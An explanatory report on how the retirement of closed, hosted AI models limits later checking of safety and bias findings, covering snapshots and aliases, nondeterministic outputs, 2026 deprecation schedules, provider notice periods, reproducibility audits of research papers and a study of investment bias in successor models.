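# Keeping Safety Evidence Replayable After Closed AI Models Are Retired

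## What is lost when a hosted model is switched off

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of their strongest models closed, which means they don't release the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Independent researchers learn about closed models mostly by sending them text and reading the replies. Developers regularly withdraw older models, and the public can then no longer query them. The only remaining evidence of a withdrawn model's behaviour is what somebody saved, so those records determine how much of an old safety finding a later reviewer can check.

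### Testing a model from the outside

Programs send text to a hosted model and receive its responses through an API (application programming interface). An evaluator writes a script that sends a prepared list of requests, stores each response and grades it. For long lists, the grader is often another language model, called a judge model, which applies a written rule.

Suppose an evaluator sends a closed model 1,000 requests for harmful material, such as phishing emails and poisons. A judge model classifies 970 responses as refusals and 30 as answers, and the evaluator reports that the model answered 3% of the requests.

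An outside evaluator can record only part of what produces a hosted model's response. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), an experiment on six hosted models, recorded the model name requested, the name returned, the host, the time of the calls and every setting sent. It listed the providers' default sampling settings as "unknown" because the services do not disclose them. A response depends not only on the model's weights but also on the developer's hidden instructions (the system prompt), filters, the routing of requests and the numerical precision of the computation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees fixed weights for each model identifier, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour.

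A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with its own identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records three such changes to the alias chat-latest between August and November 2026. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) followed the name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten releases in nineteen months. An evaluator who recorded only that name, without a date, could not say which model had answered the 30 requests. A name without a date can be either an alias or a snapshot: claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. For the version of GPT-4o inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* lists only chatgpt-4o-latest and no dated snapshot.

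Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be shut down on a stated date. Until then the model works as before, and people can still run tests on it. At shutdown, which Anthropic calls retirement, requests to the model start to fail, but only on the service that is ending access. OpenAI defines shutdown as the end of access through its standard API, and some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity afterwards. Cloud companies that resell models set their own shutdown dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it in April 2026. A shutdown also does not mean that the developer has deleted the weights.

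### Four meanings of "replay"

A reviewer who wants to replay the 3% test may mean any of four checks, each requiring more than the one before.

*Recomputation* means calculating the published figure again from stored scores. With 1,000 rows marked "refused" or "answered", a reviewer can count the 30 answered requests and catch any arithmetic error. The reviewer can also use the rows for analyses that the evaluator never did. If the rows include the topic of each request, the reviewer might find that 22 of the 30 answers came from 100 requests about chemistry, a rate of 22% compared with 3% overall.

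*Re-scoring* grades the stored responses again, with the same rule or a new one. It checks whether the 30 answers really were harmful and whether the 970 refusals really were refusals. One study suggests that this can matter a good deal. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two judge models graded the same 35,005 responses from two small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Meta's Llama 3.1 70B marked 1,955 of them (5.6%) as complying with a harmful request, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku marked 2,915 (8.3%). Llama had marked most of the added cases as refusals. An evaluator who archives only the 30 alarming responses therefore discards the refusals, where a stricter judge might find more harmful answers.

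Providers also retire models used as judges. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 19 February 2026 as the retirement date of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reader can still grade Larsen's responses with a newer judge, or with Llama, whose weights are public, but can no longer grade them with the same Haiku model through Anthropic.

*Re-execution* means sending the same 1,000 requests to the same model again. Stored files cannot replace it because they do not prove that the responses came from the model or that 30 was a typical count.

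A *new question* is an input that nobody tried while the model was available, such as the same requests in Swahili or with a jailbreak (a wording that gets round refusals) invented a year after the shutdown. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, distinguish between the record of a decision, the system that made it, and that system's behaviour under other inputs. A durable record preserves what happened but does not reproduce what the model would have done with a different input, although an archive with many similar requests may support a guess.

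In the table each row adds to what the row above it contains.

| What somebody kept | Recomputation | Re-scoring | Re-execution | New question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 3% figure | No | No | No | No |
| The 1,000 scores | Yes | No | No | No |
| The requests and responses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The weights, with software to run them | Yes | Yes | Approximately | Yes |

The "yes" at the bottom right depends on whoever holds the weights, normally the developer, agreeing to run them. It also depends on the rest of the served system. If a filter had stopped some of the 1,000 requests before they reached the model, the weights alone might now answer 80 of them instead of the original 30. Both counts would be correct, but for different systems. If the developer kept the weights but no one kept the responses, the developer could produce new evidence, but reviewers could not examine the original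 30 responses.

### Why the same request can bring a different response

The word "approximately" in the table applies even to models still in service. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the service draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the service always takes the most probable token, so the same request should return the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

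Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences between repeated runs of a model mainly to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch whose size depends on traffic, and standard software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the resulting tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the text then continues from a different word.

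An AI developer sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the developer used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. This software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. Exact repetition is therefore possible for someone who runs the weights and controls the software. A different graphics chip or software version can still change the numbers, so an archive built for exact repetition has to cover the chip and software version as well.

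Customers of a hosted model have had weaker tools for reproducing its outputs. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" when customers send the same settings and the same seed, a number that fixes the random draws. OpenAI also provides a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when it alters its configuration. It has estimated that its numerical set-up changes perhaps a few times a year. Matching codes do not guarantee identical outputs either. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, written for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, includes a demonstration in which two of three runs with the same prompt and seed produced the same story, and the third departed from it after two sentences.

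A seed also does not control the rest of the served system. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled image inputs. It kept the model names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Providers are also removing some controls. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so evaluators using that version cannot request temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that at temperatures above zero, small differences in the computed probabilities can also affect which token the service draws.

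Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, five times each at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of the prompts received different labels in different runs. Some of this variation came from the judge, which occasionally gave identical texts different labels. Large hosted models may also behave differently from small ones. An overall rate is less affected. If responses to separate requests vary independently, chance alone will rarely move the count of 30 by more than about 15 between two runs. A second run with 24 or 38 answers would therefore support the published 3%, while a run with 70 would suggest that something in the system had changed. Rerunning a test on a hosted model is a reasonable way to check a rate, but not the exact wording of any single response.

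Tests of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to repeat because the test environment has to match too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 mid-task states of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and let a fixed script, with no model involved, continue from there. The five replays agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files lacked the position in the random number stream that determined when a tool would fail. A reviewer who compared the replays only with each other would have missed the error.

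### Who needs evidence about a retired model

Investigators and courts tend to examine incidents late, when the model involved may already have been shut down. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice in March and the developer shuts the model down in June, an expert witness who reviews the case the following year can establish from the stored conversation what the model wrote. But the witness cannot test whether it would have written the same thing without one misleading sentence in the patient's message, because that would require running the model again.

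Researchers who compare generations of models also lose access, which Anthropic lists among the downsides of retirement. If someone devises a better test in 2027, they can run it only on models still available then, so the trend line can't include models that have already been retired. Other fields have rules against this kind of loss. *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* (Cohen, 2026) explains that most funders of quantitative research require scholars to keep their data so that others can check the conclusions and reuse the material.

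Developers depend on old results too. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish safety comparisons between a new version and earlier ones. Suppose the successor to the model in the 1,000-request test answers only 10 of the requests, and the developer reports that harmful answers have fallen by two-thirds. That claim about a current product depends on the old count of 30 being accurate. A fair comparison also requires re-scoring the old responses if the developer has since changed judges, and running the old model on the new requests if the list has changed.

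There is a sensible case against keeping retired models available for testing. A model that no longer runs can do no further harm, and both Anthropic and OpenAI describe their newer models as safer. Computing capacity and testers' time are also scarce. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and evaluators who spend time on retired models have less time for the ones people are using.

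This seems right for the search for new flaws. A jailbreak that works only on a model nobody can access doesn't need fixing, and keeping every old model available for such searches would be hard to defend. The argument is much weaker against keeping evidence that already exists, since saving 1,000 responses on the day of the test takes almost nothing away from an evaluator's current work. The argument also doesn't help the patient in March, or a buyer weighing the claim that harmful answers fell by two-thirds.

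A model that is switched off in one place may still be running in another. The Canadian developer Cohere withdrew a version of its Command R model from its API in September 2025, but Amazon kept serving it on its cloud until August 2026. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point.

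## The 2026 shutdowns and the published findings they affect

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI ended API access to GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first version of GPT-4o and several early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) calls the announcement of this shutdown the largest deprecation notice to date. Researchers had used GPT-4 in thousands of papers, and nobody can now rerun those experiments through OpenAI's standard API.

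### OpenAI's schedule

OpenAI announced the October shutdown on 22 April 2026. It wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. The table combines the August and November versions of *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of shutdowns. Each model's age starts from the date in the snapshot's name (June 2023 for gpt-4-0613).

| Model | Snapshot | Announced | Shutdown | Age at shutdown |
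|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | gpt-4-0613 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 30 months |
| GPT-4o, first version | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| o1 | o1-2024-12-17 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 22 months |
| o3-mini | o3-mini-2025-01-31 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 21 months |
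| o4-mini | o4-mini-2025-04-16 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 18 months |
| o3 | o3-2025-04-16 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o, last version | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 26 months |

*Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported on 27 October that OpenAI had switched off the older GPT-4 and o1 versions. By 18 November, OpenAI had removed the models scheduled for October from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

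GPT-5 and o3 are due to be shut down on 11 December. OpenAI documented GPT-5 unusually well. Abraham and Bucknall describe a forty-page safety report that gives scores for several variants, broken down by category. After the shutdown, outsiders who doubt a score will not be able to check it by testing the model through the standard API.

People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT lost it much earlier than people who used it through the API. OpenAI (2026) said it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February and leave the API unchanged. Four days after that date, OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for the version inside ChatGPT. The dated GPT-4o snapshots kept working, but they were not necessarily the version ChatGPT users had talked to. Since February, researchers who want to know how ChatGPT's GPT-4o treated distressed users have had to rely on saved conversations.

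Some studies test a model after fine-tuning it (training it further on extra examples). When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions of that model, and it is closing the fine-tuning service as well. Since 7 May 2026 it has accepted no fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and from 6 January 2027 existing self-serve customers will also be unable to start new jobs. A reviewer at an organisation new to the service therefore cannot repeat a fine-tuning experiment on OpenAI's self-serve platform, even if the original model is still available.

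Shutdown dates are not always clear. In August, OpenAI's list gave two dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. One table listed it as shut down on 26 March 2026, and another listed it as due to shut down on 23 October. Someone who finds a result for that model from June 2026 cannot tell from the list whether the model was still available then. OpenAI also postpones shutdowns. It first scheduled gpt-4o-realtime-preview, a voice model, to end on 24 March 2026, then changed the date to 7 May.

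### The closure of the Evals platform

OpenAI has also been closing its Evals platform, where customers could store a set of test requests, run it on a model and grade the responses. It announced the closure on 3 June 2026, made existing evaluations read-only from 31 October and scheduled the dashboard and API to shut down on 30 November. It recommends that customers move to Promptfoo, another testing tool. In *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, Gonzales (2026) was still advising developers on 1 December about what to move first.

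An evaluator who loses stored responses from a model still in service can send the requests again and get a fresh set. For GPT-4, this stopped being possible on 23 October, 38 days before the platform's closure date. If the 1,000 responses in the earlier example had come from GPT-4 and existed only on the platform, an evaluator who did not export them in time would have only the published 3% figure.

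The closure also includes the graders, the rules that decided whether a response passed. A reviewer who has the responses but not the graders can grade them by a new rule, but can't check whether the evaluator applied the original one correctly.

OpenAI planned to remove reusable prompts, which customers stored on its servers and called by an identifier, on the same day. A test script that calls a stored prompt does not contain the prompt's wording, so a reviewer who receives only the script would not know what the evaluator asked. OpenAI had already shut down the Assistants API, an older interface for building chatbots and agents, on 26 August. Test scripts written for it no longer run without changes, even on models that are still available.

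It is hard to say how much safety evidence existed only on these services. Evaluators could easily export the material while the services were running, and those who did lost very little.

### Notice periods and contracts

The shortest notice on OpenAI's list was three days. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced the withdrawal of four Codex models, which wrote computer code, and it shut them down on 23 March. After researchers objected, OpenAI let them apply for continued access through its Researcher Access Program. One of the four models, code-davinci-002, is listed again with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024, so some access probably continued until then. Researchers can copy files in three days, but they can rarely plan, pay for and run a repeat of a study in that time.

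OpenAI has since published minimum notice periods. There were none in a version of its list whose latest entry is from November 2025. By August 2026 it promised at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but said previews might get only two weeks. It reserved the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. By mid-November it had added image-generation models to the three-month group. On 10 November it gave three months' notice for gpt-image-2, compared with six months for the image models it deprecated in June.

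*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compares what providers promise with what they do. On 29 October 2026, Facchini collected the public documentation, policies and terms of use of six companies and classified 43 passages by what each committed the company to. The table shows the results for the five companies whose notice periods Facchini reports, along with Kim's figures for Anthropic's past retirements.

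| Company | Notice stated for standard models | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 60 to 114 days for the Claude models in Kim's table |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI, which hosts other developers' models | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date on record for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

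Facchini was able to compare promised and actual notice periods in two cases, OpenAI's and Mistral's, and both companies gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice for GPT-4.1. Thirteen days earlier, it had given GPT-5.1 the full six months.

Two cases are too few to show a habit, though. In Kim's table, OpenAI gave 181 to 184 days' notice, about six months, for GPT-4 Turbo Preview, o1-mini and the models it shut down in October. Facchini coded the passages alone, with help from a language model, so some of the classifications could be wrong. But the dates for GPT-4.1 are on OpenAI's own list, so the gap between three months and six does not depend on that coding. The stated period looks like a company's usual practice, which it can depart from when it wants to.

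Facchini counts Google's notice period from an announcement on 18 February 2026 to the shutdown on 1 June. But Kim found that Google had first set 31 March as the firm shutdown date and postponed it in early March. If the February announcement gave the March date, customers initially had only about six weeks' notice.

A contract could bind a provider more firmly than a web page. But none of the contracts Facchini reviewed guaranteed a stable model or promised to announce changes, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service. Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability. Mistral's terms promise reasonable notice but don't specify a number of days. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, which let it end an agreement on 30 days' notice. These are standard terms, and a large customer may be able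 to negotiate better ones. An evaluator without a better contract relies on a web page that the provider can rewrite, as OpenAI did for image models.

Every notice period in the table is shorter than a year. Facchini points out that New York City treats a bias audit of an automated hiring tool as valid for up to a year. An employer could therefore hold a valid audit of a tool whose underlying model has already been retired.

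Longer notice helps only people who act on it. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved software off models and services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withdrawn. Of 3,933 changes linked to completed shutdowns, 72% came after the shutdown date. Two people checked a sample of 300 matched changes by hand, and correcting for false matches based on their labels raised the estimate to 82%. The estimate was 89% for Anthropic's retirements and only 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, for which OpenAI gave a year's notice.

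That comparison probably overstates the effect of notice, because leaving the Assistants API required rewriting software, which may have forced people to plan. The data also come from programmers, not evaluators, and only 40% of the genuine late changes repaired something that had broken. Still, evaluators may not be much more punctual, so a notice period is a poor substitute for saving responses on the day of the test.

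### Access that depends on the host, redirects and suspensions

Someone who misses a developer's shutdown date can sometimes still find the model on another company's cloud. Amazon's cloud listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic's shutdown date. Ku and Siddiqui found that Google's cloud also set later dates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic withdrew on 19 February 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of the two judges in Larsen's study of refusals, so for a while a Google customer could still have regraded the responses with that judge.

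The other host may also add its own filters, which can change the result of a refusal test. Abraham and Bucknall note, for example, that Microsoft's cloud applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.

A host can also stop offering a model before the developer does. Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-request service on 14 May 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can still run that model because DeepSeek published the weights, but outsiders can no longer test a closed model once its last host withdraws it.

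Some withdrawn models are replaced without an error message. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and from 8 October it sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recorded the change in its changelog, but Facchini found that the responses did not disclose it. A redirect is in some ways worse for a reviewer than a shutdown, because the script still runs and can produce a table of results for the wrong model, with no error to show that the original has gone.

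Access can also stop without a deprecation. Anthropic's Fable models were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes the interruption to the US government suspending access. A notice period for retirements doesn't protect against this. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with the same weights but a new safety filter. A test run in early June and repeated in July would therefore have measured the same model without and then with the new filter.

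### How long closed models last

Ku and Siddiqui report Siddiqui's census of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months and the mean was 18.72. The times ranged from 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years.

These figures are only a rough guide. The 22 cases are a sample. Siddiqui took the release dates from an earlier version of the census, and they may not match the day a particular service first offered a model. The census also still lists 16 October 2026 as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.5, a planned date that Google later moved to 20 October. Finally, the census leaves out models that are still running, some of which will have long lives, so the median for all models is probably higher than 16 months.

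Even a two-year lifespan is short compared with the time academic publishing takes. Researchers need time to run a study and write it up, and peer review then takes months more. Readers who want to check the result start after that.

### Research papers that depend on withdrawn models

Dong and colleagues measured how the shutdowns affect research into language processing. They collected all 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, as of 24 June 2026, and used a language model to list the models used in each paper. They checked 100 papers by hand and found 94.6% of the extracted names correct. A second language model, run on the same papers, agreed with the first on 96.7%. The researchers then matched the names to the shutdown dates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish.

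They found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from one of these three companies. Of those papers, 71.6% used at least one version that the provider had deprecated, and 34.3% used at least one that it had shut down.

Many of the experiments behind the 71.6% figure were still repeatable in June, because a deprecated model works until its shutdown date. The 34.3% includes papers that compared several models, only one of which had been shut down. In 1,348 papers, about 7% of the total, none of the closed models from the three companies was still available, so nobody can repeat any of those papers' closed-model experiments through an official service.

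The losses have almost certainly grown since June. GPT-4 appears in 6,513 of the papers, more than any other closed model, and OpenAI ended access to it in October. GPT-4o appears in 6,502, and OpenAI is due to retire its last dated API snapshots in January.

Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. For names such as "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole model family, which can be wrong when a provider retires versions at different times. Readers of a paper that says only "GPT-4o" cannot tell whether it used the snapshot that ended in October or one that runs until January. Dong and colleagues regard their totals as lower bounds because more than a quarter of the mentions could not be matched to any dated release. They propose a reporting checklist to fill such gaps.

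Medical research shows a similar pattern. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched abstracts from 2022 to early 2026 in PubMed, a database of medical papers. They counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most frequently used models, across 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of these mentions, the provider had retired the model before publication or was due to retire it within two years after. In 2.9%, the provider had retired it before publication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was especially affected, with 57 of the 172 papers that used it published after Anthropic had retired it.

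Because the researchers read only abstracts, they will have missed exact versions that authors gave in the main text. Their figure is also out of date, because they counted GPT-4o, with about 1,300 papers, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since announced one for its remaining snapshots. The study itself illustrates the problem, since Wolfrath and colleagues extracted the model names with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 through Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI will shut that snapshot down on its own API on 14 January 2027.

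Both audits count experiments that readers cannot repeat, or soon will not be able to. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published experiments. They started with 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. On closer inspection, 13 were unsuitable for a repeat. The team ran the other five and could not fully reproduce any. Two seemed partly reproducible, and three did not seem reproducible at all.

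Only five of the 85 studies got a complete reproduction attempt, but Dong and colleagues cite this result as none of 85 being fully reproducible, which suggests 85 failed attempts. The more useful finding is how few studies got that far. Missing or unusable files stopped far more studies than model changes did. Researchers can keep their own code and data complete, even though they can't control when OpenAI shuts down a model.

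All three audits cover research papers in general. They do not separate papers that test models for dangerous behaviour from papers that use them to summarise medical notes or repair code, so they cannot show what share of safety findings is affected.

Safety findings may well be more exposed to model retirements than the findings of the average paper. When researchers use a model as a tool, for instance to sort patient records, a different model can often do the same job, and readers can still check the main conclusion. But testing another model cannot confirm a claim that GPT-4 answered 3% of harmful requests. Facchini's own audit of bias in models' investment decisions is closer to a safety evaluation than most of the papers in these counts. Only one of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later.

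## Testing whether a successor model can stand in for a retired one

Providers usually recommend a replacement when they withdraw a model. A reviewer who can no longer test the old model may be tempted to test the replacement and treat its responses as evidence about the old one.

It is not always clear which model is the successor. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-4.1. When Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, it pointed customers to Gemini 3.5 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Since 8 October it has sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a reviewer who requests Gemini 3.5 Flash on the June advice now reaches a model that the advice did not mention. Cloud companies that host other developers' models also recommend different replacements for the same model, sometimes from different developers. Groq's *Model Deprecation* recommends OpenAI's GPT-OSS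 20B as the replacement for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier version of DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* recommended Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B, and by November 2026 DigitalOcean recommended DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Providers recommend replacement models for customers who need working software, and they don't promise identical behaviour. Together AI's *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ* answers "Not always" to the question of whether a replacement will behave exactly the same. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before they switch, which they can do only while the old model is still running.

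### The same startup with different founders

Facchini asked language models to act as venture capitalists. Each request described the same startup, which had an AI tool for learning languages, and gave the founder's name, pronouns and university. The model had to answer whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's details changed between requests, so any consistent difference in the answers had to come from them.

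Facchini used 36 names, three female and three male for each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each name appeared with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology), giving 216 founder profiles. Facchini sent each profile 25 times, so one run of one model took 5,400 requests.

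Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. On 18 and 19 October 2026, six models each judged the original startup and five others. The three rounds totaled 248,400 requests over 13 months.

The main result is the elite gap, which is the average amount offered to founders from elite universities minus the average offered to other founders, counting a refusal to invest as zero. Facchini does not claim that the gap is unfair, because an investor may have good reasons to value an elite degree. The gap suited the study because it was large and every model seemed to have it.

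By September 2026, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its 2025 name, which referred to a dated snapshot. Facchini could no longer access the original Google, Mistral and DeepSeek models through the same services.

### How GPT-4.1 changed under the same name

GPT-4.1 invested in every founder in both years, but its elite gap fell by nearly a quarter, from EUR 16,950 to EUR 12,966. In 2025 it offered more to founders with French names than to those with White American names, but a year later that difference had disappeared. It also offered less to graduates of Chinese and British universities than to graduates of American ones, and these penalties shrank over the year by 60% and 79% respectively.

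The evidence for a change is stronger for the whole pattern than for any one part. Facchini tested nine effects together and found a difference between the years that chance alone would produce about once in 200 times (p = 0.005). When Facchini tested each effect separately, with a correction for making nine tests, none of the changes was statistically significant. These tests treated the 36 names as the sample, not the 5,400 responses, because a result for "French founders" that rests on six names might only reflect those names.

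The October round helps show how much GPT-4.1 varies over a short period. Its elite gap was only about EUR 700 larger than in September, whereas the gap had fallen by about EUR 4,000 over the preceding year. For female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names, the changes over the year were at most about twice those over five weeks, so the yearly changes could be ordinary variation.

The wording of the requests cannot explain the change. Facchini saved the prompt files from both years, and they are identical byte for byte. That leaves something on OpenAI's side, and here Facchini distinguishes between two kinds of change:

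- *Version drift* means that the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs it, for example with a new safety filter or different default settings. Anthropic did this when it brought Fable 5 back with a new filter.
- *Product drift* means that the provider removes the model or puts a different one behind its name, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Groq announced a similar change in December 2024, when it said it would answer requests for Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B for about a month before they began to fail.

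Version drift seems the more likely explanation for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI acknowledges it changes its configuration a few times a year. But the responses alone cannot rule out that a different model was served under that name.

Facchini's own records from 2025 are also incomplete. The script did not save the model name that the service returned with each response, which would have settled which model produced it. For the Google, Mistral and DeepSeek models, the providers' bills show roughly the right number of input tokens. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back to September 2025, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 produced the responses attributed to it is the script that requested it.

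Results can also change much faster than this. Claude Fable 5.1's elite gap rose by about EUR 34,000 in five weeks, from EUR 36,709 in September 2026, although Anthropic's service returned the same model name and Facchini had not changed the code or settings. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap roughly halved over the same period. It had also shifted substantially between the first and second halves of the September run, so Facchini interprets the later change as instability in that model. Facchini repeated each run only once, too few times to show how much of Claude's increase was due to chance.

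### What happened to the bias in the successors

Facchini compared each of the four original models with a newer one from the same developer. The table gives the elite gap for each.

| Developer | Original model | Elite gap | Newer model | Elite gap | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | EUR 12,966 | GPT-5.6 Sol | EUR 24,987 | Same day |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | EUR 32,141 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | EUR 21,051 | One year |
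| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | EUR 31,421 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | EUR 75,055 | One year |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | EUR 24,084 | Mistral Large 2512 | EUR 19,691 | One year |

All eight models favoured founders from elite universities, as did Claude Fable 5.1, which had no predecessor in the study, and every model that Facchini ran again in October. A reviewer who had lost access to the 2025 models could have used any of the newer ones to confirm that this bias was common.

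The gap grew in two pairs of models and shrank in the other two. Only the DeepSeek change remained statistically significant after Facchini corrected for all 36 comparisons (nine effects in each of four pairs). However, when Facchini tested the nine effects together, the newer model differed from the original in every pair.

DeepSeek's newer model also favoured elite founders in a different way. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders only 7 percentage points more often than other founders, but gave those it funded about EUR 30,400 more than other funded founders. The newer model funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave them only about EUR 9,400 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds, when the overall gap had more than doubled.

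For Mistral, even the direction of the change depends on the unit. The gap in euros fell slightly, but the gap in Cohen's d, which Facchini also reports, more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51. Cohen's d divides the gap by the standard deviation of the amounts, and the newer model's amounts varied much less. A later reviewer could not have seen this if the evaluator had published only one of the two figures.

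The year between tests makes three of the four comparisons hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 gave different results in September 2026, and Gemini 2.0 Flash might have too if Google had kept it running. Claude's jump of EUR 34,000 in five weeks is not much smaller than the EUR 44,000 difference between the two DeepSeek models. Still, DeepSeek's newer model gave similar results in September and October, and its switch from larger amounts to more frequent funding is hard to explain as noise. Facchini tested both OpenAI models on the same day, so their comparison avoids the problem. The elite gap nearly doubled in that comparison, but the increase was not significant after correction.

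The OpenAI and Google comparisons also did not use the replacements those companies recommend. Facchini tested GPT-5.6 Sol in September, before OpenAI had announced the retirement of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI later recommended GPT-6 Luna. Google had recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Facchini tested 3.7 Flash. A reviewer who followed the companies' recommendations would have tested different models and probably found different gaps.

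### A lasting bias and an expiring measurement

Facchini explains these results with a theory of *evidence anchoring*, in which how long an audit result stays valid depends on whether the property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. A preference for elite universities plausibly comes from training data and methods that developers share. If so, it belongs to the class and would survive when a provider replaces one model with another. But a figure such as EUR 31,421 describes one model on one date. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model decides when that figure stops applying, whereas with a closed model the provider decides, and the responses may show no sign of the change.

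Facchini suggests auditing for the same property again each time a provider changes its model. The alternative is to make providers keep fixed versions stable and identify the model in every response.

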